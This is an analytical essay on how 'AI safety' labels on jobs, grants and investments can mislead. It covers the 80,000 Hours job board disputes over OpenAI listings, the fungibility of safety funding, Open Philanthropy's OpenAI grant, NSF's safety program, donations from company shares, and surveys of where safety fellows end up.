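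80,000 Hours favors jobs at these companies in technical safety research, some governance research and advocacy, writing the company's rules for releasing models safely, and protecting models from theft. It advises against most other jobs, including research on more powerful models, product work, marketing, fundraising, sales and operations. It makes an exception for people who trust a company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping them, and guesses that operations work for a safety team is often useful.

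According to this career advice, "don't speed up AI" is a reasonable rule of thumb but not a decisive one. The advice includes a guess that much alignment research reduces risk on balance even when it also speeds up AI, with the caveat that people disagree about which research has done so. A reader who follows this advice therefore has to judge each job separately and know what it actually involves.

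80,000 Hours advises people who do join an AI company to keep friends outside it, be ready to quit, and watch for changes in their duties. It doesn't think the hope of changing a company's culture should be a main reason to join.

The guide draws on three surveys of people whom 80,000 Hours regards as experts: the anonymous one on capability jobs and two follow-ups. It doesn't report how many people answered the follow-ups or what they said, so the surveys aren't evidence that experts agree with the advice. 80,000 Hours discloses Karnofsky's ties to Anthropic and to 80,000 Hours' largest funder.

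In early September 2026 the guide still named the leading companies "as of summer 2024". Its list of concerns about OpenAI ended with a 2025 legal fight over the company's structure. The list left out the 2026 reorganizations of the safety teams, so an applicant who relied on the guide would have missed the news about Preparedness.

A newer 80,000 Hours page, *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, updated in September 2026, promotes nine AI career paths, such as technical research, security, policy and grantmaking, and defines them by the work rather than the employer. Another newer page, *What should you do next?*, accompanies the organization's video about OpenAI and urges people already at frontier companies to use their influence while they have it. It gives three examples from OpenAI. In the first, some current employees objected to the company's political activities and got commitments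 from it. The other two are about people who had left. Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress.

### Complaints about particular listings

In May 2023 Remmelt Ellen wrote privately to 80,000 Hours about OpenAI and Anthropic jobs on its board. Ellen thinks technical safety research at these companies does net harm. He had found an OpenAI job listed under "AI safety" that involved supporting Mac computers and audiovisual equipment, and another for a software engineer to build products. He also found Anthropic openings for a product manager and a "prompt engineer and librarian", who would find and record the best ways to instruct a model for customers' tasks.

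The companies hadn't presented these jobs as safety research. The safety label came from the job board, which had filed them under that heading.

Ellen complained publicly again in February 2024. By his account, 80,000 Hours removed one listing each time, defended the rest by pointing to its articles, and didn't answer his criticisms of those articles. One removed listing was for a software engineer on a "human data" team. Staff explained that the job now looked more focused on capabilities than the posting they had originally received. If so, a more careful first reading wouldn't have fully prevented the problem, because an employer can rewrite an advertisement after a job board approves it.

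80,000 Hours listed jobs outside safety because people could learn useful things in them. But a reader who wanted to reduce risk directly couldn't tell which jobs it had listed for that reason.

The policy later changed. In 2025, Conor Barnes, who manages the board, wrote that it doesn't post capability jobs at frontier companies and tries to avoid jobs that are safety work in name only (Barnes, in *All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies*). He asked readers to report any that slipped through.

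### The request to remove OpenAI

Raymond Arnold, who writes online as Raemon, made a broader demand in July 2024 in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (Raemon, 2024). He cited OpenAI's broken promise to its Superalignment team and the agreements that had kept departing staff from criticizing the company. He added that Helen Toner, a former board member, had said that Altman misled the board, and that several former employees doubted that the company would handle very powerful AI safely.

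Raemon thought a few people could do good at OpenAI if they had a plan and could keep their own judgment, but that a job board was the wrong way to find them. He didn't object to long articles that set out the arguments on both sides, though he disagreed with the one 80,000 Hours had published.

Barnes replied within two hours. He agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative, and he had lost confidence that it would put safety first. But he didn't see a listing as an endorsement of the employer. After the previous month's news stories, he had already cut the OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, a small share of the jobs the company advertised. He thought security staff would do good even at a reckless company, because it would still want to keep its models from leaking, and everyone else should want that too. He also thought safety researchers could do important work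 there, even with little political power.

Raemon mostly set aside the security jobs and focused on the research jobs. He asked how Barnes would know if OpenAI created useless jobs and called them "alignment". His example was an opening for an alignment researcher, whose duties included writing code for training models, running experiments, and building interfaces for workers to interact with the models. The company wanted someone who hoped to keep powerful AI under human control. Raemon guessed, with 60% confidence, that this was a capability job with some safety language added.

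Barnes pointed to the team description at the top of the same advertisement. The team was looking for ways to make AI systems follow human intent even when people could no longer supervise them directly. He thought the duties looked fine given that goal. He added that he had turned down other OpenAI jobs that sounded like safety work, because he wasn't confident they were.

Barnes and Raemon read the same page and came to opposite conclusions because Barnes was willing to trust OpenAI's description of the team and Raemon wasn't. Raemon thought the broken promise about computing power showed how little its written statements could be trusted. He also pointed out that the label could be wrong without anyone lying. A team that studies current models might be learning how to align much more powerful ones, or might mistakenly believe that it is, and an outsider would have great trouble telling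 which.

One reader asked what removing OpenAI's job listings would achieve, since OpenAI would hardly care. Raemon agreed that the field had no bargaining power. He was more worried that people who took safetywashed jobs would learn a distorted idea of AI safety and become worse researchers.

80,000 Hours kept the listings but changed the note that went with them.

| Date | Note about OpenAI on the job board |
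|---|---|
| Early July 2024 | A "leading" company, in the news over its safety work |
| July 5, 2024 | 80,000 Hours recommends specific positions and doesn't necessarily recommend others |
| August 8, 2024 | A "frontier" company; 80,000 Hours posts specific positions and mentions concerns about doing harm and about HR practices |
| March 2026 | 80,000 Hours is "only confident in recommending" safety and security roles |

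Raemon called the August version an improvement, but Barnes suspected that the two still disagreed about important things. During the dispute, another reader complained that the guide put the risk of contributing to harmful AI second in its list of drawbacks, when it should have been first. The guide now lists it first.

In March 2026 80,000 Hours was still listing OpenAI jobs in safety, policy and security.

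### Would Barnes's two tests catch a mislabeled team?

During the dispute, Barnes said he would be less willing to list a team's jobs if the team published no relevant safety research for about a year, or if OpenAI rewrote the team's stated goal to focus less on safety. He applied these criteria to the Alignment Science, Preparedness and Safety Systems teams.

OpenAI's stated goals for this work have changed little. In 2024 the Preparedness team was supposed to track and prepare for "catastrophic risks". OpenAI's later advertisement for someone to lead this work described preparing for capabilities that create "new risks of severe harm", according to *OpenAI is looking for a new Head of Preparedness*. That wording is slightly weaker but covers the same subject. In June 2026 OpenAI was still hiring people for Alignment Science to build alignment methods that would keep working as models improve.

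Barnes was least sure about Safety Systems, where he saw an extra risk of safety work blending into product work. The 2026 reorganization changed who led Safety Systems, but there is no sign that OpenAI rewrote the team's goal.

The publication test is harder to apply. OpenAI as a whole has kept publishing safety research, and safety's share of its blog posts rose in Finke's count, but that count doesn't separate the teams. Preparedness also mainly tests models, so it could do its job well while publishing few papers.

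Superalignment, the best-known failure, would have passed both tests while it lacked the promised computing power. It published research five months before OpenAI closed it, and its stated goal never changed.

The tests also did not capture the change at Preparedness. Later in the month that Barnes named them, OpenAI moved Mądry to reasoning work. OpenAI and the *Financial Times* disagree about whether the team still exists, but it might pass Barnes's tests under either account, as long as someone publishes its work and the goal stays on the website.

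Barnes offered these only as examples of evidence that would change his mind, and he didn't wait for either. He cut the OpenAI listings after people resigned and explained why. Former staff's accounts of their resources and daily work are probably a better guide than a team's description, though they usually come too late for those who have already joined.

### What readers infer from a listing

In June 2026, 80,000 Hours wrote in its job board's FAQ that it endorses "the role, not the organisation". It thinks a listed job may be among the best opportunities for some of its readers, either because the work is useful or because they would learn from it. The absence of a listing doesn't imply approval or disapproval.

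Owen Cotton-Barratt, who joined the 2024 discussion, thought many readers would still assume that 80,000 Hours endorses every organization on its job board, because it is known for helping people do good with their careers and does more or less endorse many of those organizations. He said he would reconsider if a survey found that fewer than 10% of users saw a listing as an endorsement, but nobody seems to have run one.

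The closest thing to data is an informal Twitter poll by Yonatan Cale, who was criticizing the 80,000 Hours job board for mixing jobs that do good directly with jobs that mainly build skills. Of the 140 people who voted, 55% hadn't known this and thought it mattered. The sample is small and probably consists mostly of his followers. 80,000 Hours rewrote its explanations, and in September 2023 Cale considered the problem mostly solved, but in August 2026 he wrote that the board looked misleading again.

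Another commenter in the 2024 discussion thought a listing also implies that the company is run well enough for a newcomer to do the job. Someone who joined Superalignment would have been surprised to spend so much time asking for computing power. Applicants can read a correct description of the work and still not know whether they will get the resources to do it.

An applicant may also take a listing as independent confirmation that a job is safety work, when the board is mostly repeating the company's description. For employers and types of jobs it knows, 80,000 Hours normally looks at the details of a new opening for less than a minute, which is too short to learn much that the applicant couldn't get from the same advertisement. It does consult experts about employers and types of jobs it doesn't know, and Barnes had clearly thought about OpenAI's teams. If Dana's chatbot job had appeared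 on the board, she might have checked it less carefully than if she had found it herself.

A disclaimer helps only if people read it, and one user reported on July 24, 2024, nearly three weeks after the first rewrite, that she couldn't find the disclaimer. A year later, another user followed the links from an 80,000 Hours video about AI risk and found that three of the top five jobs were at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The guide on whether to take such jobs was much harder to find.

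A commenter named Elizabeth doubted that any disclaimer could work. If a careful adviser lists a job at a company it openly distrusts, readers may conclude that the job must be extraordinarily good. Habryka wanted 80,000 Hours to be blunter. He compared it to a rating agency, which is useless if it can't give bad ratings, and drafted a note comparing a job at OpenAI to working at a tobacco company to make tobacco less harmful. Cotton-Barratt thought courtesy keeps small quarrels from growing, but he accepted the tobacco comparison after some rewording.

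### The proposal for two lists

Cotton-Barratt proposed splitting the job board into two lists. One would contain only jobs at organizations that 80,000 Hours endorses, where a new employee can do good by helping the employer succeed. The other would include any job that might do good, and would ideally appear under a different name. If two lists were too crude, the board could grade employers as fully or partly endorsed.

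Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, preferred to sort by job. Readers would first see jobs in which anyone who got hired would probably do good, and would have to click "show more" to see those that need careful thought. He thought this was worth doing only if many users were newcomers who ignore disclaimers. He saw nothing contradictory about a very useful job at a harmful company.

Either version would have helped with Ellen's examples, since an IT support job at OpenAI wouldn't have made the first list. Neither would help as much with a job like Dana's. If the reviewer believes the advertisement, a mislabeled job can still get onto Kaufman's first list, where readers would trust it even more. Cotton-Barratt's version makes this mistake less likely, because judging an employer takes less inside knowledge than judging each job.

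The job board's staff already rate some jobs and use the ratings to decide which appear first. Readers would learn more from seeing those ratings than from a listing alone, though a rating based on a quick look could give them false confidence.

The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board labels each opening with its "routes to impact". (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited time and money.) In June 2026 it listed OpenAI's Alignment Science job under both direct impact and skill-building. These labels answer Cale's complaint, since readers can see why a job is there, but not Raemon's, because the direct-impact label depends on the same judgment about what the team really does.

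### Which mistake is worse?

A job board may divert someone by listing a mislabeled job, but if it leaves out a useful one, someone who would have been good at it may never apply. Raemon asked Barnes what probability of mislabeling would lead him to remove a job, but Barnes didn't feel able to give one.

Whether a job board should list OpenAI's safety roles depends on how many people the listing influences, and which ones. Elizabeth argued that anyone capable of useful safety research at OpenAI has already heard of the company, so the listing mostly affects people who are undecided. Raemon agreed. He guessed that only about one in 200 effective altruists had the skills to make joining OpenAI worth considering, and he didn't think those people found jobs through the board. Kaufman accepted that the safety listings did little good, but thought they also did little harm.

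Some invented numbers show how much this matters. In Dana's case, believing a false label cost 3.5 and distrusting an accurate one cost 4. Let p be the chance that a job is mislabeled. If the label is accurate, let a be the chance that the person who takes the job does so only because of the listing. If it is wrong, let b be the chance that the listing diverted that person from somewhere better. The board should list the job if

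4a(1 − p) > 3.5bp

If a is 5%, because nearly everyone suited to the job would have found it anyway, and b is 10%, the listing does more good than harm only if p is below about 36%. Raemon guessed 60% for the alignment job, so by his estimate the listing would do more harm than good. He imagined that Barnes might put the chance at 10%, in which case the board should keep the listing. For a new nonprofit that few people have heard of, a might be 50%, and the listing would be worthwhile if p were below 85%.

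A job board therefore does the most good by listing obscure employers, and loses the least by leaving out famous ones. Security jobs at OpenAI are an exception. Elizabeth left them out of her argument because a good security engineer might never think of applying to an AI company. It is also fairly easy to tell whether a job protects models from theft, so p is low. Barnes had a better case for the security listings than for the research ones.

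The board has less effect on senior people. Barnes estimated that more than 80% of senior hires in effective altruism are made without a public advertisement. A wrong listing is therefore more likely to mislead junior applicants. They are usually easier to replace, but the board may mislead many of them.

Barnes wouldn't list a harmful job in the hope that a reader would do less harm in it than the next applicant, because he thinks this would be too morally fraught to suggest to a stranger. He might list a job in which the average employee would do harm but a typical user of the job board would do good, though he couldn't think of an example.

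### A narrower board, and other advisers

In July 2026, 80,000 Hours stopped posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. Barnes, who made the decision, explained in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* that recent models had improved faster than he expected. He thinks AI could plausibly transform the world within five years, and that experienced people would do more good by preparing for this. The board still lists jobs in biosecurity and nuclear security.

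Barnes expected to lose few users. About 88% of them had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to transformative AI since the organization first shifted toward AI in 2025. Another 4% had clicked on a balanced mix, and 8% only or mostly on other jobs. These figures count clicks, not applications, on a board that already favored AI. They also don't separate jobs at frontier companies from those at nonprofits and governments. But they suggest that an error in an AI listing could reach most of the board's users, and fewer of them will now come across a role for experienced people in another field that might have suited them better.

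The 80,000 Hours job board still lists junior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, partly because they teach habits that are useful in AI work. 80,000 Hours admits that it values these jobs differently than the charities advertising them do, since it hopes people will later use the skills on AI. It promised to make this clearer on the board. Otherwise, a charity might train someone for a year without knowing that 80,000 Hours hoped they would leave to work on AI.

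For people who want other options, 80,000 Hours recommends Probably Good, a career adviser whose job board covers a broader range of causes. An applicant who isn't sure that AI matters most can use the board to compare AI safety jobs with jobs in other fields. This helps them choose a cause, but doesn't show whether a particular job labeled as safety work is really safety work.

In *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, Joe Rogero argues that building a safe superintelligence takes far more resources than building one that merely works, and that the leading companies spend most of theirs on the second. Since nobody knows at what point further progress becomes catastrophic, he considers all of this work irresponsible on balance. Someone who follows his advice would turn down every "alignment" job at OpenAI, including the real ones, and so wouldn't need to work out which are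 real. Under 80,000 Hours' advice, applicants can take the real ones but have to be able to recognize them.

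## Grants, donations and investments made for safety

A donor who gives a company money for safety research may get that research without increasing the total amount of safety work, because the company can move the money it would have spent on the research to something else.

### Fungibility

Fungibility is the extent to which outside money or labor for a purpose lets the recipient use its own resources for something else. Suppose an AI company would spend $10 million of its own money on safety this year, and a donor gives it another $3 million for safety. Safety gets $13 million if the company keeps its own spending at $10 million, but still only $10 million if the company cuts its own spending to $7 million. In the second case, the donor has in effect paid for whatever the company does with the $3 million it saved, such as training a larger model.

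In both cases, the company could show the donor that it spent $3 million on real safety research. A gift can therefore fail even if every project it pays for is correctly labeled.

If the company cuts its own spending by only $1 million, the donor has added $2 million. A gift can also add more than its own size. If the company spends an extra $1 million because of the results, the total rises to $14 million. To tell which of these happened, the donor would need to know what the company would have spent without the gift. Last year's budget is only a rough guide, because safety budgets may be growing anyway.

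Labor can be fungible too, as in Karnofsky's warning about taking safety jobs at careless companies.

A nonprofit that only tests models for dangerous abilities has little else to spend a gift on, but its other donors may give less in response. If someone gives it $100,000 that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have provided, Coefficient Giving has $100,000 more for its next-best grant. That money will probably still go to safety, so the gift does more for safety than if a company had spent it on a larger model.

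### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, at $10 million a year for three years. The first year's payment alone was more than the roughly $9 million that 80,000 Hours counts as all donations to AI safety in 2017, so the count must leave out that payment.

*OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that OpenAI had asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything. In return, Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy received no shares. It expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from what the money paid for.

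The safety label on the OpenAI grant didn't mislead Open Philanthropy, although people sometimes cite the grant as safety money that went to capabilities, and some of it probably did. Open Philanthropy wrote that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art. It thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have "far more influence over how things play out" than groups that only worked on reducing risk. It was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect.

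Open Philanthropy never tried to restrict this $30 million grant to safety, so fungibility matters less than whether the board seat was worth the money. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. Before renewing the grant, it would also ask whether OpenAI had become a significant force for reducing risk, or was at least moving that way with Open Philanthropy's help.

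Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and encourage alignment research, and its work on RLHF grew during those three years. But Christiano and Dario Amodei, who cared about alignment, already worked there and might have done the same research without him. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, and Amodei and several colleagues began leaving in late 2020 to found Anthropic.

Karnofsky later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the board seat had let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time. He acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world. Little is public about what he changed on the board, so it is hard to say whether the grant passed Open Philanthropy's own tests.

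Open Philanthropy also had close personal ties to OpenAI. Amodei and Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI staff reviewed the explanation of the grant before Open Philanthropy published it. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this, so readers can take it into account when they see OpenAI's leaders described as "highly value-aligned".

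### What Musk v. OpenAI settled

Elon Musk, a cofounder and another early donor, gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaking a commitment to keep the lab a nonprofit. He asked the court to undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company and to send $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust, Fortune reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

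OpenAI answered that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever. It also argued that Musk knew this and sued because he couldn't control the company alone (Scripps News' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)).

On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case.

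The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI's founders had committed a "breach of charitable trust" (Michigan Public, 2026). If Musk had sued in time, the jurors and then the judge would have considered whether the founders misused his donations and broke promises to him (Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* (2026)). The verdict is not evidence either way about whether OpenAI respected its donors' purposes.

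Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that a donor can lose through delay alone, since he filed four years after his last contribution. A donor who wants to hold a recipient to a purpose should get that purpose in writing and check that the recipient is following it while the money is still going out. Open Philanthropy published its purposes for giving OpenAI $30 million, but it would have had trouble complaining about how OpenAI spent the money because the grant was for general support.

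### Early investors in Anthropic

People worried about AI risk also led Anthropic's first two funding rounds. Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype who has long funded work on existential risk, led the $124 million round in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the $580 million round in 2022.

In 2022 Dario and Daniela Amodei described Anthropic as a small group making a "focused research bet" on helpful, honest and harmless AI. Dario said it should build models close to the state of the art, because some safety problems appear only in such models. He also said it shouldn't race ahead, build larger models than its competitors, or stir up excitement about giant models.

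Anyone who listened to him knew that the money would pay for capability work. The promised restraint has lasted less well. By February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and its models are now among the most capable in the world. It has also revised its responsible scaling policy, dropping what many people had understood as a commitment to pause if the risks became too great. The company argued that holding back alone would only help less responsible competitors. If that is right, early investors who wanted a careful company at the frontier still got one, but those who wanted it to stay slightly behind the frontier did not.

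Anthropic's early funding was also harder to replace than its funding is now. In 2021 it had no product, and few ordinary investors would have funded speculative safety research, though some might have backed such a well-known team. Anthropic is now valued at $380 billion, so someone who buys $1 million of its shares today barely changes what it can afford.

Unlike a grant, an investment may return the investor's money with a profit, but those returns don't always benefit safety. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, its bankruptcy estate sold its shares in Anthropic for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors.

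### The National Science Foundation's safety program

Governments can also spend safety donors' money on work that fits a broader definition of safety than the donors' own. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds university research, ran a program called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. A learning-enabled system is any system that uses machine learning, such as a self-driving car. NSF announced plans in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) to award $20 million through the program over two years.

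Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the program for research on ways to guarantee the safety of machine learning systems. It listed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI, the same heading it used for the OpenAI grant.

In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. It published a title and a one- or two-sentence summary for each, which is enough to sort them roughly by subject.

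| Subject | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles and other autonomous systems | 6 | Finding rare traffic situations in which self-driving software fails |
| General learning methods | 2 | Detecting data unlike anything in a model's training |
| Power systems | 1 | Testing automated systems against rare events |
| Generative AI | 2 | Fail-safes for systems such as ChatGPT |

None of the summaries mentions mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Nine of the projects are mainly about ordinary reliability, while the other two could be relevant to catastrophic risk. Researchers at Harvard planned to develop mathematical assurances that generative AI will behave as intended in both the "near and long term". A team from UCLA and the University of Illinois wanted to check AI programs in critical situations and align them with human values, but also to reduce bias and ordinary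 failures.

Longer descriptions give much the same impression. The team from Nebraska and Augusta would test its methods on small real self-driving cars, according to the award abstract on Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* page. *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild* (Li and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a driving model that meets an unfamiliar object, is 95% sure it is a billboard, and concludes that driving on is safe. The example shows how dangerous false confidence can be, but a carmaker has strong reasons to fix the problem.

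Later awards were similar. One project tests self-driving cars in near-collisions, and another, worth about $1.5 million, teaches robots to help older people live at home (University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*). *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) describes an exception, an $800,000 award to two Illinois professors for monitoring and certifying large language models.

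In February 2025, 21 of the program's researchers gave short talks at the University of Pennsylvania. None of the talk titles on the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* page mentions catastrophe, deception or loss of control. The speaker from Harvard, whose project looked closest to catastrophic risk, talked about why watermarks on AI output can always be removed.

By the narrow definition of safety, the program's name misdescribes most of what it funded. But NSF didn't hide this. Its call for proposals listed robustness and reliability among the accepted notions of safety and gave healthcare, finance and criminal justice as fields of use. The call carried Open Philanthropy's logo, so Open Philanthropy can hardly have been surprised by what was funded.

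The funder may have had good reasons to pay for the program anyway. The call also mentioned methods for inspecting what happens inside a model, and systems that competently pursue "unintended objectives", which is close to what alignment researchers worry about. Most of the researchers came from control theory, formal methods (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) or the study of computer-controlled machines. Some might later apply those skills to more dangerous systems, though nobody seems to have checked whether they did.

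The workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (Alur et al., 2025), gives a different reason for public funding: companies find it hard to make money from safety, so they give it less priority. This is convincing for basic theory that no single company would pay for, but less so for tests of self-driving cars, since a crash can ruin a carmaker. The report also shows how much the vocabulary varies, because its "catastrophic failure" can be something a single household robot does in the wrong setting.

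The grant's effect is harder to judge because it depends on what NSF would have spent without it. Suppose the $5 million was part of the planned $20 million. If NSF would have spent nothing on such a program without a partner, the grant brought $20 million into the subject. If NSF would have spent the other $15 million anyway, the grant added $5 million. If NSF would have spent the full $20 million alone, the grant only freed $5 million for other science. In the first case, the grant could be a reasonable use of the donor's money even if only two of the program's eleven projects were relevant, because 2/11 of $20 million is about $3.6 million.

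### How funders screen proposals

NSF tried to keep capability work out by refusing proposals that would increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. Ren and colleagues later applied a similar capability test to benchmarks. Applicants also had to say in plain English what they meant by safety, explain why it mattered for their system, and describe how they would test whether they had achieved it. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked the required sections. Larger projects also had to run experiments on a real system.

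That rule screens out capability work much better than reliability work. Someone who proposed to raise TruthfulQA scores by training a larger model would get no grant. Wen and colleagues' work on training a model with its own labels might also have had trouble getting one, because its main results were gains on standard tasks. The search for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models worse would have had a better chance. But a plan to make Dana's chatbot follow each bank's instructions could pass if a university proposed it with rigorous tests, because NSF counted reliability as safety.

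NSF also refused to fund work on securing systems against adversaries, which would rule out useful research, including many defenses against people who want an AI model to help them build a weapon.

Funders can instead screen by subject. In *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, Schmidt Sciences seeks methods for overseeing AI systems with superhuman abilities when people can't judge directly whether the systems' work is correct or safe. It also seeks research on risks from interacting AI systems, which Delaney and colleagues found companies had barely studied. A list like this rules out most work on self-driving cars. But Wen and colleagues' paper would fit it well, because they started from the problem that people can't always judge an AI system's work.

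A funder who wants to reduce catastrophic risk could ask both which dangerous failure a project addresses and whether its result would still be useful if models became no more capable, because the two questions catch different mistakes. Neither question helps much if the project changes direction after the money arrives, as research often does. Paying in installments lets the funder reassess the project, but it takes more time from grantmakers, who already have too little.

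### Donations from company shares

People who work at or invest in a frontier AI company may later give away far more than they could have earned elsewhere. These donations could offset some, or possibly all, of the loss from mislabeled work.

Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Forbes estimated that each owned just over 1.8% of the company. At the February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, 80% of each stake is worth about $5.5 billion, or about $38 billion for all seven. That could pay for more than 30 years of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at the 2026 rate. Other employees have also pledged shares, and Anthropic has promised to match their gifts.

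Anthropic's cofounders have pledged to give to charity, but they may choose animal welfare or global health. The pledges aren't legally binding, and their value depends on the share price. In spring 2026, traders on one speculative market valued Anthropic at about $850 billion, which would make the pledges worth about $85 billion. Even if only a tenth of the lower figure of $38 billion went to AI safety, that would be $3.8 billion.

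The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that grew out of the original lab, owned about a quarter of OpenAI in 2026, a stake worth roughly $220 billion. It hired a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker to lead its life sciences work, so at least part of its money will go to causes other than AI safety.

An ordinary employee can also offset the loss by donating. Suppose Dana receives $120,000 a year in shares and gives all of it to the nonprofit she turned down, which pays its testers $150,000. Ignoring taxes and overhead, her gift covers four-fifths of another tester's salary. If the best remaining applicant is worth 6 a year there, the gift adds 4.8, which is more than the 3.5 lost when the label diverted her. But if the nonprofit has nobody to supervise another tester, the gift may add very little for years.

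Early investors in AI companies can donate much more than they invested. If someone bought $1 million of shares in 2021 instead of giving the money to nonprofits, and the shares are now worth $50 million, donating a tenth of them provides five times the original sum. But the money arrives later, when there may be less time to use it. The gain is also tied to the harm, because an AI company's shares rise most when its models become much more capable and sell well.

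Counting on donations before they arrive can send people to the wrong jobs. In spring 2026, an Anthropic employee warned against making career decisions that depended on the company going public. Another person recalled that when FTX's charitable fund suddenly promised large sums for AI safety, people who had been earning money to donate left their well-paid jobs and founded safety organizations. The fund collapsed a few months later, leaving more organizations competing for about as much money as before.

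### Whether these donors will favor their company's view

Some critics expect Anthropic's donors to fund mostly technical safety research that helps AI companies continue their work, and very little campaigning to slow or stop them. In their view, much of the new money would be accurately labeled as safety funding but spent on the wrong things. Critics who think alignment can't be solved in the time available also expect the research to reassure lawmakers while the danger grows.

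Even if nobody plans it, the colleagues and shares that can bias employees' judgment of their company could also influence their giving, especially if they use the same advisers. Critics compare this to a drug company paying for the institute that evaluates its drugs. Even if the drugs are good and the scientists honest, the institute will find it harder to announce that a drug doesn't work.

Donations by Anthropic's employees could also save the company money. If Anthropic would have paid $3 million for outside tests of its models, and its employees' donations pay for those tests instead, the company can spend that money on training. The employees would have made a sincere donation to a real safety organization, but the amount of testing would be the same.

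Anthropic's thousands of employees don't all agree, so some may donate to groups that want strict limits on the company. Government funding for AI safety is also growing. The field already depends heavily on one funder, Good Ventures, which in early 2025 provided over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety through what is now Coefficient Giving. Many organizations got around 80% of their budgets from it. As a private foundation, Good Ventures can't pay for political campaigns and can do little to support lobbying. Individual donors can do both, and thousands of them might fund work that one cautious foundation wouldn't.

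One critic offered predictions that could show who is right by about 2031. If the worry is justified, Anthropic shares will supply more than 40% of the money for AI safety nonprofits, and organizations that call for binding limits on frontier companies will grow more slowly than the rest of the field. The critic will concede if more than half of the money comes from outside the industry and safety groups' findings lead to binding limits on Anthropic. The share of funding would measure the nonprofits' dependence, but slow growth would be weaker evidence of bias, since groups that want limits might also grow slowly because they ran poor campaigns or couldn't find staff. Records of which groups asked these donors for money, and which they turned down, would be more useful.

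## How many safety-trained people end up in other work?

A few researchers have used LinkedIn profiles or surveys of former fellows to count how many people who trained for AI safety now do something else. The samples are small, and nobody asked the fellows whether an "AI safety" label had misled them.

### Clay's 647 profiles

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* estimates that about 80% of 647 people from nine fellowships were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Clay chose fellowships that he thought could lead directly to a job. The sample included 218 people from MATS and 118 from the Centre for the Governance of AI. He found them all on LinkedIn, extracted some of the information with AI tools, and judged for himself whether each person worked in AI safety. He worked quickly, without a formal definition of AI safety work, and called the result "directional".

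In reply to a reader, Clay estimated that 4.5% of these people, or around 30, worked at frontier companies, not counting anyone explicitly on a safety team.

Clay didn't break the 30 down by role, so we can't tell how many of them went into capability work. They could include people who train larger models, but also people who protect models from theft, write policy or run an office. The 30 are also a minority of those who left the field. If 20% of the 647 worked outside AI safety, that is about 129 people, so at least 99 of them worked somewhere other than a frontier company.

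The 4.5% could be too low because it leaves out alumni who don't mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. Clay estimated that he had found only a third to a half of all alumni. MATS, for example, counts 446 alumni, about twice as many as he found. A commenter suspected that many of the missing people had left AI safety for fields where the name MATS means less to employers. Others may be senior people who removed it to get fewer messages. If Clay found half the alumni, and the other half were three times as likely to hold the kind of job counted in the 4.5%, the true share would be 9%.

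Some of the 647 were still in a fellowship, so they hadn't yet had a chance to take a job elsewhere. Another 213 came from four programs that mainly prepare people for policy or journalism. If none of the 30 came from those four, the share among everyone else would be 6.9%. Clay also left out Anthropic's own fellowship, which has the closest ties to a frontier company.

### What MATS alumni reported

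In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ended in summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one person (1.4%) chose "working/interning on AI capabilities".

MATS later published a correction that listed three alumni from these programs who had chosen the capability category. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, and another described the work as "alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". The third was helping startups meant to improve AI safety, which doesn't sound much like capability work. Two of the three had first answered in September 2024, too late for the published statistics. Adding them gives three people out of 74, or 4.1%. In a discussion earlier in 2024, MATS had given a figure of 3.7% and mentioned an alumnus who joined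 a company's capability team and then moved to safety projects as soon as possible.

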